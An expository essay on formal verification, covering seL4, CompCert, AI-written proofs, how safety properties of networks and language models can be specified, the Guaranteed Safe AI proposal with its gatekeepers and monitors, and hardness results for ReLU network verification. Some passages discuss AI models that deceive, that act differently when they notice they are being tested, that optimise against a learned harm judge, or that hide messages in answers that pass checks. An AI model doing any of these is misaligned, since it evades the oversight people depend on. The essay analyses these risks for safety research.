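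People wrote the proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, by hand. It shows that the C code always behaves as a more abstract specification of the kernel allows, so it covers what the kernel does as well as whether it crashes. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, counts 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers 7,500. The proof is written in Isabelle, a proof assistant that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. It takes up 200,000 lines, or 23 for each of the 8,700 lines of C. The whole project, including design and new tools, took about 25 person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts the proof at 20 person-years, or half a working day for every line of code.

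Even this effort would not have been enough for an arbitrary kernel. Klein, Andronick and colleagues designed seL4 to make verification tractable (*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*). For instance, it mostly runs with interrupts switched off, so the proof does not have to consider another task breaking in at every instruction. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of start-up and assembly code were correct. The team later proved that the compiled code matches the C code, so they no longer had to assume the compiler was correct.

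CompCert addresses compiler errors with a proof that any output it produces for a source program behaves as that program allows. The proof does not guarantee that every program will compile. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reports that the proof had by then taken 50,000 lines of Coq and 4 person-years. The seL4 project's website quotes a study that tested compilers on randomly generated programs. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no case in which the then-current development version of CompCert produced wrong code, but they had found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

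### AI-written proofs

Such proofs were rare for decades because they took so much human labour. Kleppmann notes that they required PhD-level training and that most industrial engineers never used them. By late 2026, AI systems could write most of the proof text. A checker examines each step, so a proof written by an AI is no less reliable than one written by a person.

Paraskevopoulou, in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), used Claude to prove one stage of a compiler correct. She gave guidance but wrote none of the proof code. Claude used the proof for a closely related stage as a template, and that proof had taken experts several months. Philipp, in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), had AI agents write security software along with its proofs, and estimates that supervising them cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification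 by hand. The company Theorem reports a larger saving in *lf-lean*. Its AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof assistant to another with about two days of human work, and the company estimates that doing this by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years. This result is weaker evidence about new software, because the originals already existed and the same definition of a correct translation applied to all of them.

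The largest project so far verified software in everyday use. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The proofs cover every input of up to 64 megabytes, more than 2^500,000,000 possibilities. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that years of automated testing had missed.

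As machines write more proofs, more depends on the checker being correct. AI agents are very good at finding errors in Lean's checker, and in August 2026 the proof assistant's developers published two reports on such errors. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that, in response, Lean now comes with four additional checkers so that users can compare their results. Claude wrote one of them and, under close human supervision, proved that it accepts only consistent mathematics, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. That checker checks the 2.5 million lines of Lean's main library in about 100 seconds.

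No checker can determine whether the specification matches what people intended. Philipp's prover confirmed 49,280 separate conditions, but some defects were found only through tests with known answers, trials with other software, or human review. For most of the code, the proofs covered only run-time errors. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to writing the specification and choosing the right model of the system. They work for a company that sells verification, but Philipp's results support their argument.

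### What a trained network lacks

People wrote the code in nearly all these cases, and AI agents wrote it in the newest ones. Both used programming languages with functions, loops and named variables, and even the machine code in Anthropic's project came from such source code. A proof can refer to the purpose of each part of the program. For the sorting routine mentioned earlier, one step might be to show that after k rounds the first k items are in order. Authors can also change a program to make it easier to verify, as eBPF programmers do when they cap a loop and as the seL4 team did throughout.

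A trained network has no such purposes, and editing its weights to simplify a proof may change its answers on many unrelated inputs. Developers can still restrict the architecture and the training. Sound approximation also carries over to networks, because interval arithmetic works on weighted sums as it does on C code.

Specifications are harder to replace. For Astrée, the rules of C already defined run-time errors. CompCert's specification came from the meaning of the source and target languages, and Anthropic's team derived theirs from the libraries' existing tests. The seL4 team had to write their own, but they knew what a kernel should do. A feedforward network automatically satisfies many of the ready-made specifications because it has no loops that could run forever and no pointers that could be invalid, but it can still misclassify every image. A useful specification has to define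 which outputs are correct, and nobody has one for tasks such as recognising dogs.

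## Which safety-relevant behaviours can be written as checkable properties

We can require that an image classifier keep its answer when one pixel changes slightly without having to define what a dog is. Most specifications that researchers check are partial in this way, ruling out some bad outputs without constraining the rest. The value of a proof then depends on how closely the formula matches what people meant. The match is good for simple statements about numbers, worse for text, and worse still for a model's intentions and its effects on the world.

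### Properties of numbers

Suppose a network f sets the flow of an infusion pump, and no patient should receive more than 5 millilitres an hour. If X is the set of permitted sensor readings, the specification is an output range:

for all x in X: 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 5.

Here the formula means what it appears to mean, but it is far from a full description of a good pump, since a pump that never delivers anything also satisfies it.

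Robustness to small input changes is almost as easy to write. Bollig gives a version that covers a whole set R of reference images:

for all x in R and all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε: f assigns x and x′ to the same class.

The distance d adds up the changes in all pixels. The formula is meant to express that the answer should not change if the picture still looks the same, but pixel distance is a poor measure of visual similarity. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can change thousands of values without anyone noticing, while darkening a dozen pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. If R contained every possible image, we could turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat in steps no larger than ε, and the classifier would have to keep its answer at each step. Only a classifier that gives every image the same answer would satisfy the property. Researchers therefore usually take R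 to be a finite set of test images, so the proof does not cover new photographs.

Monotonicity in a named input compares two runs. A bank may want a higher income, with nothing else changed, never to lower an applicant's credit score. If income is input i, the specification is:

for all x, x′: if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other j, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Real applicants usually differ in more than one respect, and the formula does not constrain how the model compares a high earner with large debts to a low earner with no debts. The formula can also be written only for an input with a known meaning, such as income in a credit model. No single pixel of a photograph represents a concept that a bank or a doctor would use.

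Bollig's specification language can express all three properties. It combines linear arithmetic over the real numbers with statements of the form "network N maps x to y". Richer languages of this kind can make checking harder. The language can also express the fairness property described earlier. A lending model can ignore ethnicity, as that property requires, and still discriminate by using postcodes that reveal ethnicity.

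### Properties of text

For a language model, let G(p) be the set of texts it can generate from prompt p, and let S be a list of forbidden strings. The specification is:

for all prompts p of at most L tokens, all y in G(p) and all s in S: y does not contain s.

The guarantee that no prompt makes a model reveal a particular password can be written as an exact formula, but whether any model can satisfy it depends on how the model picks its tokens. In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every token a positive probability, so any model that samples from all tokens has some chance of producing the password and violates the guarantee. Developers can instead have the model always pick the most probable token, or they can change the guarantee to an upper limit on the probability that the model reveals the password.

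People who write such a list usually want to keep the model from revealing certain information, but the formula restricts only spelling. A model that prints the password backwards still satisfies the formula, as does one that gives forbidden instructions in French when the list is in English. Longer lists help only against the rewordings that somebody thought to include.

Since nobody can list every harmful text, developers train a second network J on examples that people have labelled. J reads a prompt and a reply and returns a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more harmful. The specification becomes:

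for all prompts p of at most L tokens and all y in G(p): J(p, y) < 0.5.

A machine can evaluate this property as easily as the pump's limit. In principle, a verifier could treat the model and the judge J as one large network and check its output range. But the specification then contains an unverified network. A proof would establish that J never flags the model's output as harmful, which is the same as harmlessness only if J is always right. Verifying J first would require a definition of harm, and developers trained J because they had none.

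J's accuracy in tests is weak evidence that a model verified against J is safe. Suppose a model writes a million texts, of which 10,000 are harmful, and J misses 1% of those, or 100. The developers then retrain the model until a verifier proves that it cannot write any text that J would flag. Every harmful text the model can still write is one that J misses, and the 1% miss rate cannot be used to estimate how many there are. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes this as a case of Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks human judgement in normal conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. The paper adds that most sources of data about human preferences do not determine a unique reward function (a formula that scores outcomes), even with unlimited data.

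A partial remedy is for people to write the formula and use networks only for single concepts within it. In "if there is a pedestrian ahead, the car brakes", a network might identify pedestrians, while the rest is ordinary logic. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to specification from 0 to 7 by the safety they would provide if they worked. They place this approach at level 4 and a plain-English rule interpreted by a black-box AI at level 2. The unverified part is smaller and easier to test, but a car can still hit a pedestrian that the network fails to recognise.

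### Beliefs and consequences

On a common definition, a speaker deceives by asserting something they believe to be false in order to make someone else believe it. For a model M, the specification would be:

for all p, all y in G(p) and all claims c: it is not the case that y asserts c, M believes c to be false, and M intends the reader to believe c.

Only the first condition concerns the output, so an input-output formula cannot express the other two. Suppose two models give the same replies to every prompt, including the same false answer to some question. One learned the error from its training data, while the other has the correct answer stored in its weights and gives the false one anyway. They share every behavioural property, yet only the second could be lying. Fox makes this point about traits that depend on how a machine works. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same obstacle in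 practice, since a verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network to check that a chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful.

One behavioural substitute is to require a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt mentions that its developers are watching. This is a precise property of two runs, and it is useful because models can recognise tests, but a model that lies in both cases would still satisfy it.

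Harm in the world depends on what happens after the model has produced its output, so the specification needs a world model W, a mathematical description of what each output would cause. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British government research programme, suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing:

for all x in X: Pr_W(harm after f(x)) − Pr_W(harm after no action) ≤ δ.

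Doing nothing is a poor baseline for a medical system that ought to treat the patient. "Harm" has disputed edge cases, and whether advice causes harm may depend on many facts that W leaves out. However, desired behaviour can be easier to formalise for a whole system than for its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can formalise the safety of a self-driving car even though they cannot formalise what it means for its object detector to be correct.

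Some tasks that we can specify completely still need machine learning, because their answers are easier to check than to find. Claude's software proofs are an example, since a checker could confirm them without anyone having to verify Claude. Bollig remarks that someone who could define "dog" precisely would probably not need the network, which suggests that completely specified tasks need no machine learning. This is true of two of Bollig's own examples, computing a maximum and sorting, since ordinary algorithms do both.

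### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues want to bring this kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the physical world. They define a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and be conservative where possible.

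The guarantee can cover the AI system itself or only its outputs. In the second case, a gatekeeper checks each action the network proposes and allows it only if it comes with a valid proof of safety.

For example, suppose a network controls a water heater, and the specification is that the temperature T never exceeds 50 degrees. Each minute the network proposes to add u degrees, from 0 to 3, and in the world model the tank loses between 1 and 2 degrees. The tank may lose only 1 degree, so the next temperature is at most T + u − 1, and the gatekeeper accepts u only if T + u − 1 ≤ 50. At 49 degrees it allows up to 2, and at 50 degrees up to 1. Adding nothing is always allowed, so a tank that starts at or below 50 never exceeds 50, whatever the network proposes, and the proof doesn't depend on the network's weights.

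But suppose someone insulates the tank and the loss falls to half a degree. At 49 degrees the gatekeeper still allows 2 degrees of heating, and the water reaches 50.5. This happens because the world model no longer describes the tank, even though the proof contains no error.

### The critics and the reply

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that the proposal has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because developers must now convince everyone that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time listing specific threats and asking whether each is real. Andrew Dickson argues that proofs will only ever concern simplified representations of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers proved that its software would run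 as designed but proved nothing about the landing itself. Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

Ammann replies that a world model must be sound but need not be exact. The heater's model only bounds the heat loss between 1 and 2 degrees. For the same reason, it does not need the complete data about initial conditions that Dickson thinks such models require. This answers the demand for precision, but engineers still need a way to find limits that are certain to hold. Ammann's own example of a good abstraction is a table-tennis robot whose designers modelled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and she notes that this model has no certified error bound. Very cautious limits also make safety harder to prove. If the heater's model allowed the water to warm by 5 degrees a minute on its own, even switching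 the heater off would not be provably safe for long. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on the reply, calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible.

Ammann's second line of defence is a monitor that compares observations with the world model and switches to a cautious backup controller when they diverge. Such a monitor is useful even with a real guarantee, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and the monitor can detect when they fail. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but goes too far in objecting that they would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But a monitor may detect a failed assumption too late. In the heater example, the first sign of the new insulation could be a reading of 50.5.

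The two sides disagree most concretely about machines that synthesise DNA. An earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines should come with safety proofs. Hatfield-Dodds understood this to mean proving that each sequence is harmless to humans, which he says would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann suggests a cautious test for viruses that would check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the sequence if any pair could let the virus in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. In another comment, Omohundro says that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would have to be unable to make any others. He says that he and Tegmark never proposed to work out which sequences are safe. His version is much easier to check, because it depends on whether a sequence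 is on the list rather than on whether it would cause harm. People would still have to judge what is harmful when they write the list.

Dickson also expects any guarantee to cover only short periods, and a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues supports his concern. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. Ammann accepts this limit and has the verifier check every few steps that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety, and hand over control before that stops being true. This works for a heater or a power grid if such a backup exists, but not for irreversible actions.

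Dickson also doubts that engineers will get proofs rather than estimates. Ammann answers that there are more than these two options. A proof can show that the chance of overheating is at most 1%, or that an estimate of that chance will converge on a correct limit given enough computation. The second kind of proof is much weaker, because at any given moment the estimate may not yet account for an important way the system could fail.

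Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. Ammann agrees but considers this irrelevant, because the guarantees concern a formal world model that contains small networks at most. She also concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, since natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. It suits electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite such closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is necessary. Ammann answers that verified infrastructure would limit the damage a dangerous AI could do. That is a reasonable case for the work, but it is a weaker claim than a guarantee about the AI's own behaviour.

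A capable AI might also hide messages in answers that pass every check. Ammann would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one, which leaves the AI a single bit of choice, whether to answer or decline. One commenter noted that the time the AI takes to answer can also carry information, and another asked what share of economically valuable work has unique answers that a machine can check.

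Ammann and Dickson both expected AI to get better at writing proofs, and it has. Dickson argued that modelling and specification are harder, and that AI would not help enough with them until it was already dangerous. Ammann expected AI assistants to draft models and find gaps in specifications, with people auditing the result. The large AI-written proofs of 2026 do not show who was right, because they concern software, where the source code and the rules of the programming language provide most of the model.

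### What happened to the programme

The main attempt to carry out the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple directed the programme at first, and Ammann directs it now. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees for AI applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how the chain works, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

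The programme then moved away from physical applications. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million effort to train AI systems for the gatekeeper workflow. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the skills needed anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It had hoped to show that deploying AI through a gatekeeper was much safer than offering a general chatbot, but risky models became openly available sooner than it expected. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects to find out whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure.

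These reasons concern timing and politics, so the change of course does not show that the critics were right about world models. As a result of the change, the planned second round will not test whether they were. Ammann also writes in the plan, in line with Hatfield-Dodds's view, that as proofs scale up, trust concentrates in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must audit carefully.

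*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model of their surroundings together with a simplified version that a verifier can analyse. It cites research in which the simplified version's error can be measured. A gatekeeper could add that error to its safety margin, as long as the measurement still holds where the agent operates.

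Most theorems and experiments on verifying networks concern output ranges, robustness and, less often, monotonicity. For language models, the nearest equivalents are exact statements about tokens, such as that the output never contains a listed string. Harm can be checked when a network controls something simple enough to model, such as a vehicle that must not leave its lane. A verifier can also bound the score a learned judge gives, but the result is only as reliable as the judge. No method that uses only inputs and outputs can establish that a model is not deceiving anyone, so verifying this would require examining the network's internals.

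## Feedforward networks: decidable, but hard even when small

A ReLU network has finitely many activation patterns, and within each one its output is a linear function of its input. Verification is therefore decidable, because a verifier can check every pattern even though it can't try every real-valued input. The problem is still hard in the worst case, and most of the obvious ways to simplify the network leave it just as hard. Unless stated otherwise, specifications here consist of linear inequalities on the inputs and outputs, such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and N(x) ≥ −0.5.

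### One linear program per activation pattern

A linear program is a list of linear inequalities, usually with a linear quantity to maximise or minimise. Algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time. To find out whether a ReLU network can violate a specification, a verifier can proceed as follows:

1. Choose "on" or "off" for every neuron.
2. Replace each neuron that is on by its weighted sum t, and each neuron that is off by 0. The network is now a single linear formula.
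3. Require t ≥ 0 for each neuron that is on and t ≤ 0 for each one that is off, so that only inputs with this activation pattern count.
4. Add the limits on the input, and solve the linear program to see whether the output can break its limit.
5. Repeat for every other pattern.

The example network N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x from 0 to 2, violates the specification N(x) ≤ 0.9. Its two neurons give four activation patterns.

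| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Inputs with this pattern | Formula for N(x) | Range of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | x − (x − 1) = 1 | 1 |
| on | off | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | 0 to 1 |
| off | off | x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | none | – | – |

The largest output is 1, so the specification fails, and x = 1 is a counterexample. The smallest output is 0, which proves the earlier specification N(x) ≥ −0.5. The last pattern is impossible because x would have to be at most 0 and at least 1.

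With k neurons there are 2^k linear programs, so this procedure always halts, and it is sound and complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that it takes polynomial time if k is bounded. A bound of 10, for example, gives at most 1,024 programs. For larger k, the procedure quickly becomes impractical.

The same idea shows that finding a violation is in NP. The activation pattern serves as a certificate, and solving one linear program checks it. Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, using the violating input itself as the certificate. But a certificate must be short, and they did not show that a violating input could always be written with few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange filled this gap using the fact that a linear program with a solution has one with polynomially many digits, so if a violating input exists, a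 short one does too.

### Why a fast verifier would solve 3-SAT

To prove that the problem is also NP-hard, we turn any 3-SAT formula into a network that violates its specification exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "A or not B or C", it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c).

This is 0 for the only assignment that makes the clause false (a = 0, b = 1, c = 0) and 1 for every other assignment. The network sums the results for all m clauses, and the specification is that the sum never reaches m.

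The construction works if every input is 0 or 1, but the inputs are real numbers. If all of them are one half, the expression inside the ReLU is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so every clause yields 1 and the sum is m, even for a formula that no assignment satisfies. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs with a small subnetwork whose output was supposed to reveal whether an input was close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange show that it fails, since it accepts one half too. They replace it with

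ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere else. A counterexample must now make this expression zero for every input as well as bring the clause sum to m, so every counterexample is a satisfying assignment. (Katz and colleagues repaired this half of their proof themselves in 2021.)

Building the network takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time verifier that is sound and complete for all ReLU networks would solve 3-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

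### Fewer layers and simpler weights

The networks in this proof are artificial, so it is natural to hope that some modest restriction excludes them. Sälzer and Lange tested several, starting with depth. They fit the construction into a single hidden layer by having the network compute

(sum over inputs of ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½)) − (sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)),

where each clause has its own version of the last expression. For n inputs between 0 and 1, the sum over inputs is the total distance from one half. It is at most n/2, and reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The sum over clauses is zero only if every clause is satisfied. So the output reaches n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and one hidden layer with 2n + m neurons is already enough for NP-hardness.

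The problem also remains NP-hard if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any fixed positive fractions c and d, as in networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange's proof uses eight layers, and they do not treat networks with both three weight values and a single hidden layer. The problem is still NP-hard if each neuron has at most two inputs.

### A whole truth assignment in one number

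These constructions all have one input per variable, so they don't show hardness for networks with few inputs and narrow layers. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that finding a violation is NP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons in each hidden layer. In their construction, only the depth grows with the size of the formula.

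They store all the truth values in the digits of the input, written in base 4, with 1 for true and 3 for false. "A true, B false" becomes 0.13 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. With these digits, every valid input lies either between 1/4 and 1/2 or between 3/4 and 1, so a ReLU network can output 1 on the lower interval, 3 on the upper one, and rise steadily in between. Binary digits would not work, because the leading binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½ and the output of a ReLU network cannot jump. Once the network has the leading digit a, it computes 4x − a, which removes that digit and shifts the others one place left.

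To evaluate a clause, the network sets a flag to 3/4 and goes through the digits in order. The flag drops to 0 at the first digit that satisfies the clause. The network moves each digit to the end of the number after using it, so after n steps the digits are back in their original order for the next clause. For example, with the formula "(A or not B) and (not A or B)" and the input 7/16, the flag for "A or not B" drops to 0 but the flag for "not A or B" stays at 3/4, and the output is 3/4. For the input 5/16, where both variables are true, both flags drop to 0 and the output is 0.

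But the verifier must consider every number from 0 to 1, and almost none of them are valid encodings. Bournez and colleagues therefore add a subnetwork that detects invalid inputs. One could detect them with a function F that removes the leading digit if it is 1 or 3, and otherwise returns 1. After a wrong digit, the value stays at 1 because F(1) = 1. Applying F n times gives 0 at the 2^n valid encodings and nowhere else. For two variables, the valid encodings are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16.

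F jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, so the network replaces each jump with a steep slope of width ε. This introduces false zeros, but each lies within ε of a valid encoding, possibly one with too few digits. Another subnetwork fills in the missing digits with 1s. One neuron in each layer carries the result of this test to the end, where the network adds it to the number of unsatisfied clauses. The final output is 0 for some input if the formula is satisfiable, and at least ½ for every input otherwise.

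This proof relies on extremely precise arithmetic because later layers magnify small errors, and ε must be small enough to allow for this. By the paper's formula, 20 variables and 80 clauses need ε = 4^−9,722, or 2^−19,444, whereas the smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 2^−149. If the single input has only 16 bits, a verifier can try all 65,536 values. Verification is therefore tractable when the network has a single input of fixed precision, but narrow layers alone are not enough.

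### Rounded weights

With many inputs, fixed precision no longer helps, because one bit per input is enough to encode a truth assignment. Developers often quantise networks, storing the numbers with few bits to save memory and energy. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that finding a violation remains NP-complete for quantised networks. The 3-SAT construction needs only enough bits to count the clauses and the values 0, ½ and 1, which any useful format can represent. The problem is in NP because a violating input now has a fixed number of bits and can serve as the certificate.

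An earlier result by Henzinger and colleagues (2021) had seemed to show that quantisation makes verification harder, because they proved a version of the problem PSPACE-hard. Alsmann and colleagues trace the difference to two other features of that version. It allows bit-vector specifications, which can refer to single bits, as in "the last bit of the output is 0". It also supplies the number of bits separately from the network, as an ordinary number. Writing "1,000,000" takes only seven digits but asks for a million bits per value, so a short problem can describe an enormous calculation. The problem becomes PSPACE-hard only when both features are present:

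| Number format | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Network already stored in its format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point format, supplied separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point format, supplied separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

The top row applies to a network that already runs on a particular chip, so quantisation makes verifying it neither easier nor harder in terms of these classes.

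### Noisy weights

Perhaps some networks are hard to verify only because their weights line up exactly, in a way that training would never produce. If so, adding a little random noise to the weights should make them easy to verify. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programs is slow on some specially constructed problems, but fast on average once noise is added to their numbers.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tests this idea mathematically. An adversary picks a network, and then every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. Soltanalian proves that no sound and complete verifier can run in expected polynomial time for every network the adversary picks, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP in polynomial time, which most complexity theorists doubt.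 The result again holds even for networks with one hidden layer, and with at most three inputs per neuron.

The usual reduction would fail under the noise, because a single unsatisfied clause changes the output by only a small constant, while the noise comes from thousands of weights. Soltanalian therefore starts from a stronger theorem, which says that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The maximum output of each resulting network is at least m/60 above or below the threshold, where m is the number of clauses. The noise shifts the output by less than m/100 on average, and the chance that it changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8).

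The theorem shows that verification can be hard even without exact coincidences between weights. But the adversary still designs the network before noise is added, so the theorem does not show that trained networks are usually hard to verify, and Soltanalian does not claim this.

### Restrictions that work

Some restrictions make verification tractable but greatly limit what the network can compute. If every hidden layer has one neuron and the network has one input, verification takes polynomial time, because the output can only rise or only fall as the input increases. Bournez and colleagues show that such a network with L hidden layers has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces, which a verifier can list. The network cannot compute its input's distance from one half, because that distance falls and then rises. It is still unknown whether verification is tractable for two or three neurons per layer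 when the input can be any number from 0 to 1.

Limiting both the number of inputs and the number of layers reduces the computation needed for verification. The neurons in N switch on at x = 0 and x = 1, which divide the number line into three intervals, so a verifier needs three linear programs instead of one for each of the four on-off patterns. The reduction grows quickly with the number of neurons. With two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on along a straight line in the plane. A layer of 100 neurons has 2^100 on-off patterns, about 10^30, but 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so nearly all of those patterns are impossible.

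*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an algorithm for any number of layers. The algorithm lists the regions for the first hidden layer, splits each one along the boundaries where neurons in the next layer switch, and repeats this through the last hidden layer. It then solves linear programs for each final region. With d inputs, h hidden layers and at most n neurons per layer, the running time grows roughly as n^(hd), which is polynomial in n if h and d are fixed.

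Both limits are needed. Verification is NP-hard even with one hidden layer if the number of inputs is unlimited, and even with one input if the number of layers is unlimited. With both limits, the exponent still grows quickly with the number of inputs and layers. A controller with five sensor readings and two hidden layers of 50 neurons can have up to about 5.6 trillion regions by this count. The method suits a network that sets a pump's flow from two or three readings, but not one that classifies photographs with thousands of pixels.

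A better algorithm would avoid the growing exponent if its running time grew as the same fixed power of the network's size for every number of inputs d, with d affecting only a constant factor. Froese and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists, even for networks with one hidden layer, unless FPT ≠ W[1], a widely believed conjecture of complexity theory, is false. They also prove that listing the regions is essentially optimal if the exponential-time hypothesis is true. OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm, which Computational Complexity describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, contradicts that hypothesis. But the algorithm is only slightly faster than the hypothesis allows, so a somewhat weaker lower bound may still hold. FPT ≠ W[1] is a weaker assumption and may also still be true. So the exponent probably has to grow with the number of inputs, but the proof no longer establishes how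 fast.

These hardness results apply to the worst case within each class. Practical verifiers rule out many activation patterns at once, and they often succeed on networks with too many regions to list.

### Smooth activation functions

Everything so far assumes that the network is piecewise linear. Many networks instead use smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, e^x/(e^x + 1), which rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. No finite list of linear formulas describes such a network exactly, and it is not known whether exact verification is decidable.

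Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, link this question to one that the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and the logical words "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". He asked whether this is still true if the statements can also use the exponential function. Isac and colleagues consider networks that may combine ReLU, the sigmoid, the similar function tanh, and a function based on the logarithm, and prove that verifying them is decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. If the answer is no, verification could still be decidable for smaller classes, such as networks with only sigmoids.

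Exact ties are a large part of the difficulty. A computer can calculate a sigmoid to any number of digits. If a network's largest output is 0.7000001 and the limit is 0.7, calculating enough digits will show the violation. But if the largest output is exactly 0.7, every calculation leaves a small interval around 0.7, so calculating more digits never establishes whether the two numbers are equal or differ at a later digit.

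Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, would provide the missing information. Roughly, the conjecture is that exponentials satisfy only the algebraic equations that follow from basic rules such as e^(a+b) = e^a·e^b. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that if the conjecture is true, the answer to Tarski's question is yes. In March 2026, Berarducci and Gallinaro gave a new proof in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, but they also had to assume the conjecture. Tarski's question was still open in September, according to *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026). In November, *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026) still treated Schanuel's conjecture as unproved.

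An engineer can avoid the question by accepting a small tolerance. If the verifier may give either answer when the largest output is within, say, 0.001 of the limit, it never has to detect an exact tie. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that the problem with a tolerance is NP-complete, for smooth activations as well as for ReLU. So if the specification leaves a margin, verifying smooth networks is, for most practical purposes, decidable but hard, as it is for ReLU networks.

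### Real numbers and floating-point arithmetic

A margin also helps with rounding errors, since only the results on quantised networks apply to rounded arithmetic. Consider

M(x) = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000, for x from 0 to 1.

In exact arithmetic M(x) = x, so a verifier would correctly prove that M(1) ≥ 0.5. But near 100 million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so the chip rounds 100,000,001 down to 100,000,000 and M(1) comes out as 0. Subtracting 100 million before adding x would give 1, so two chips that order the operations differently can get different results from the same weights and input.

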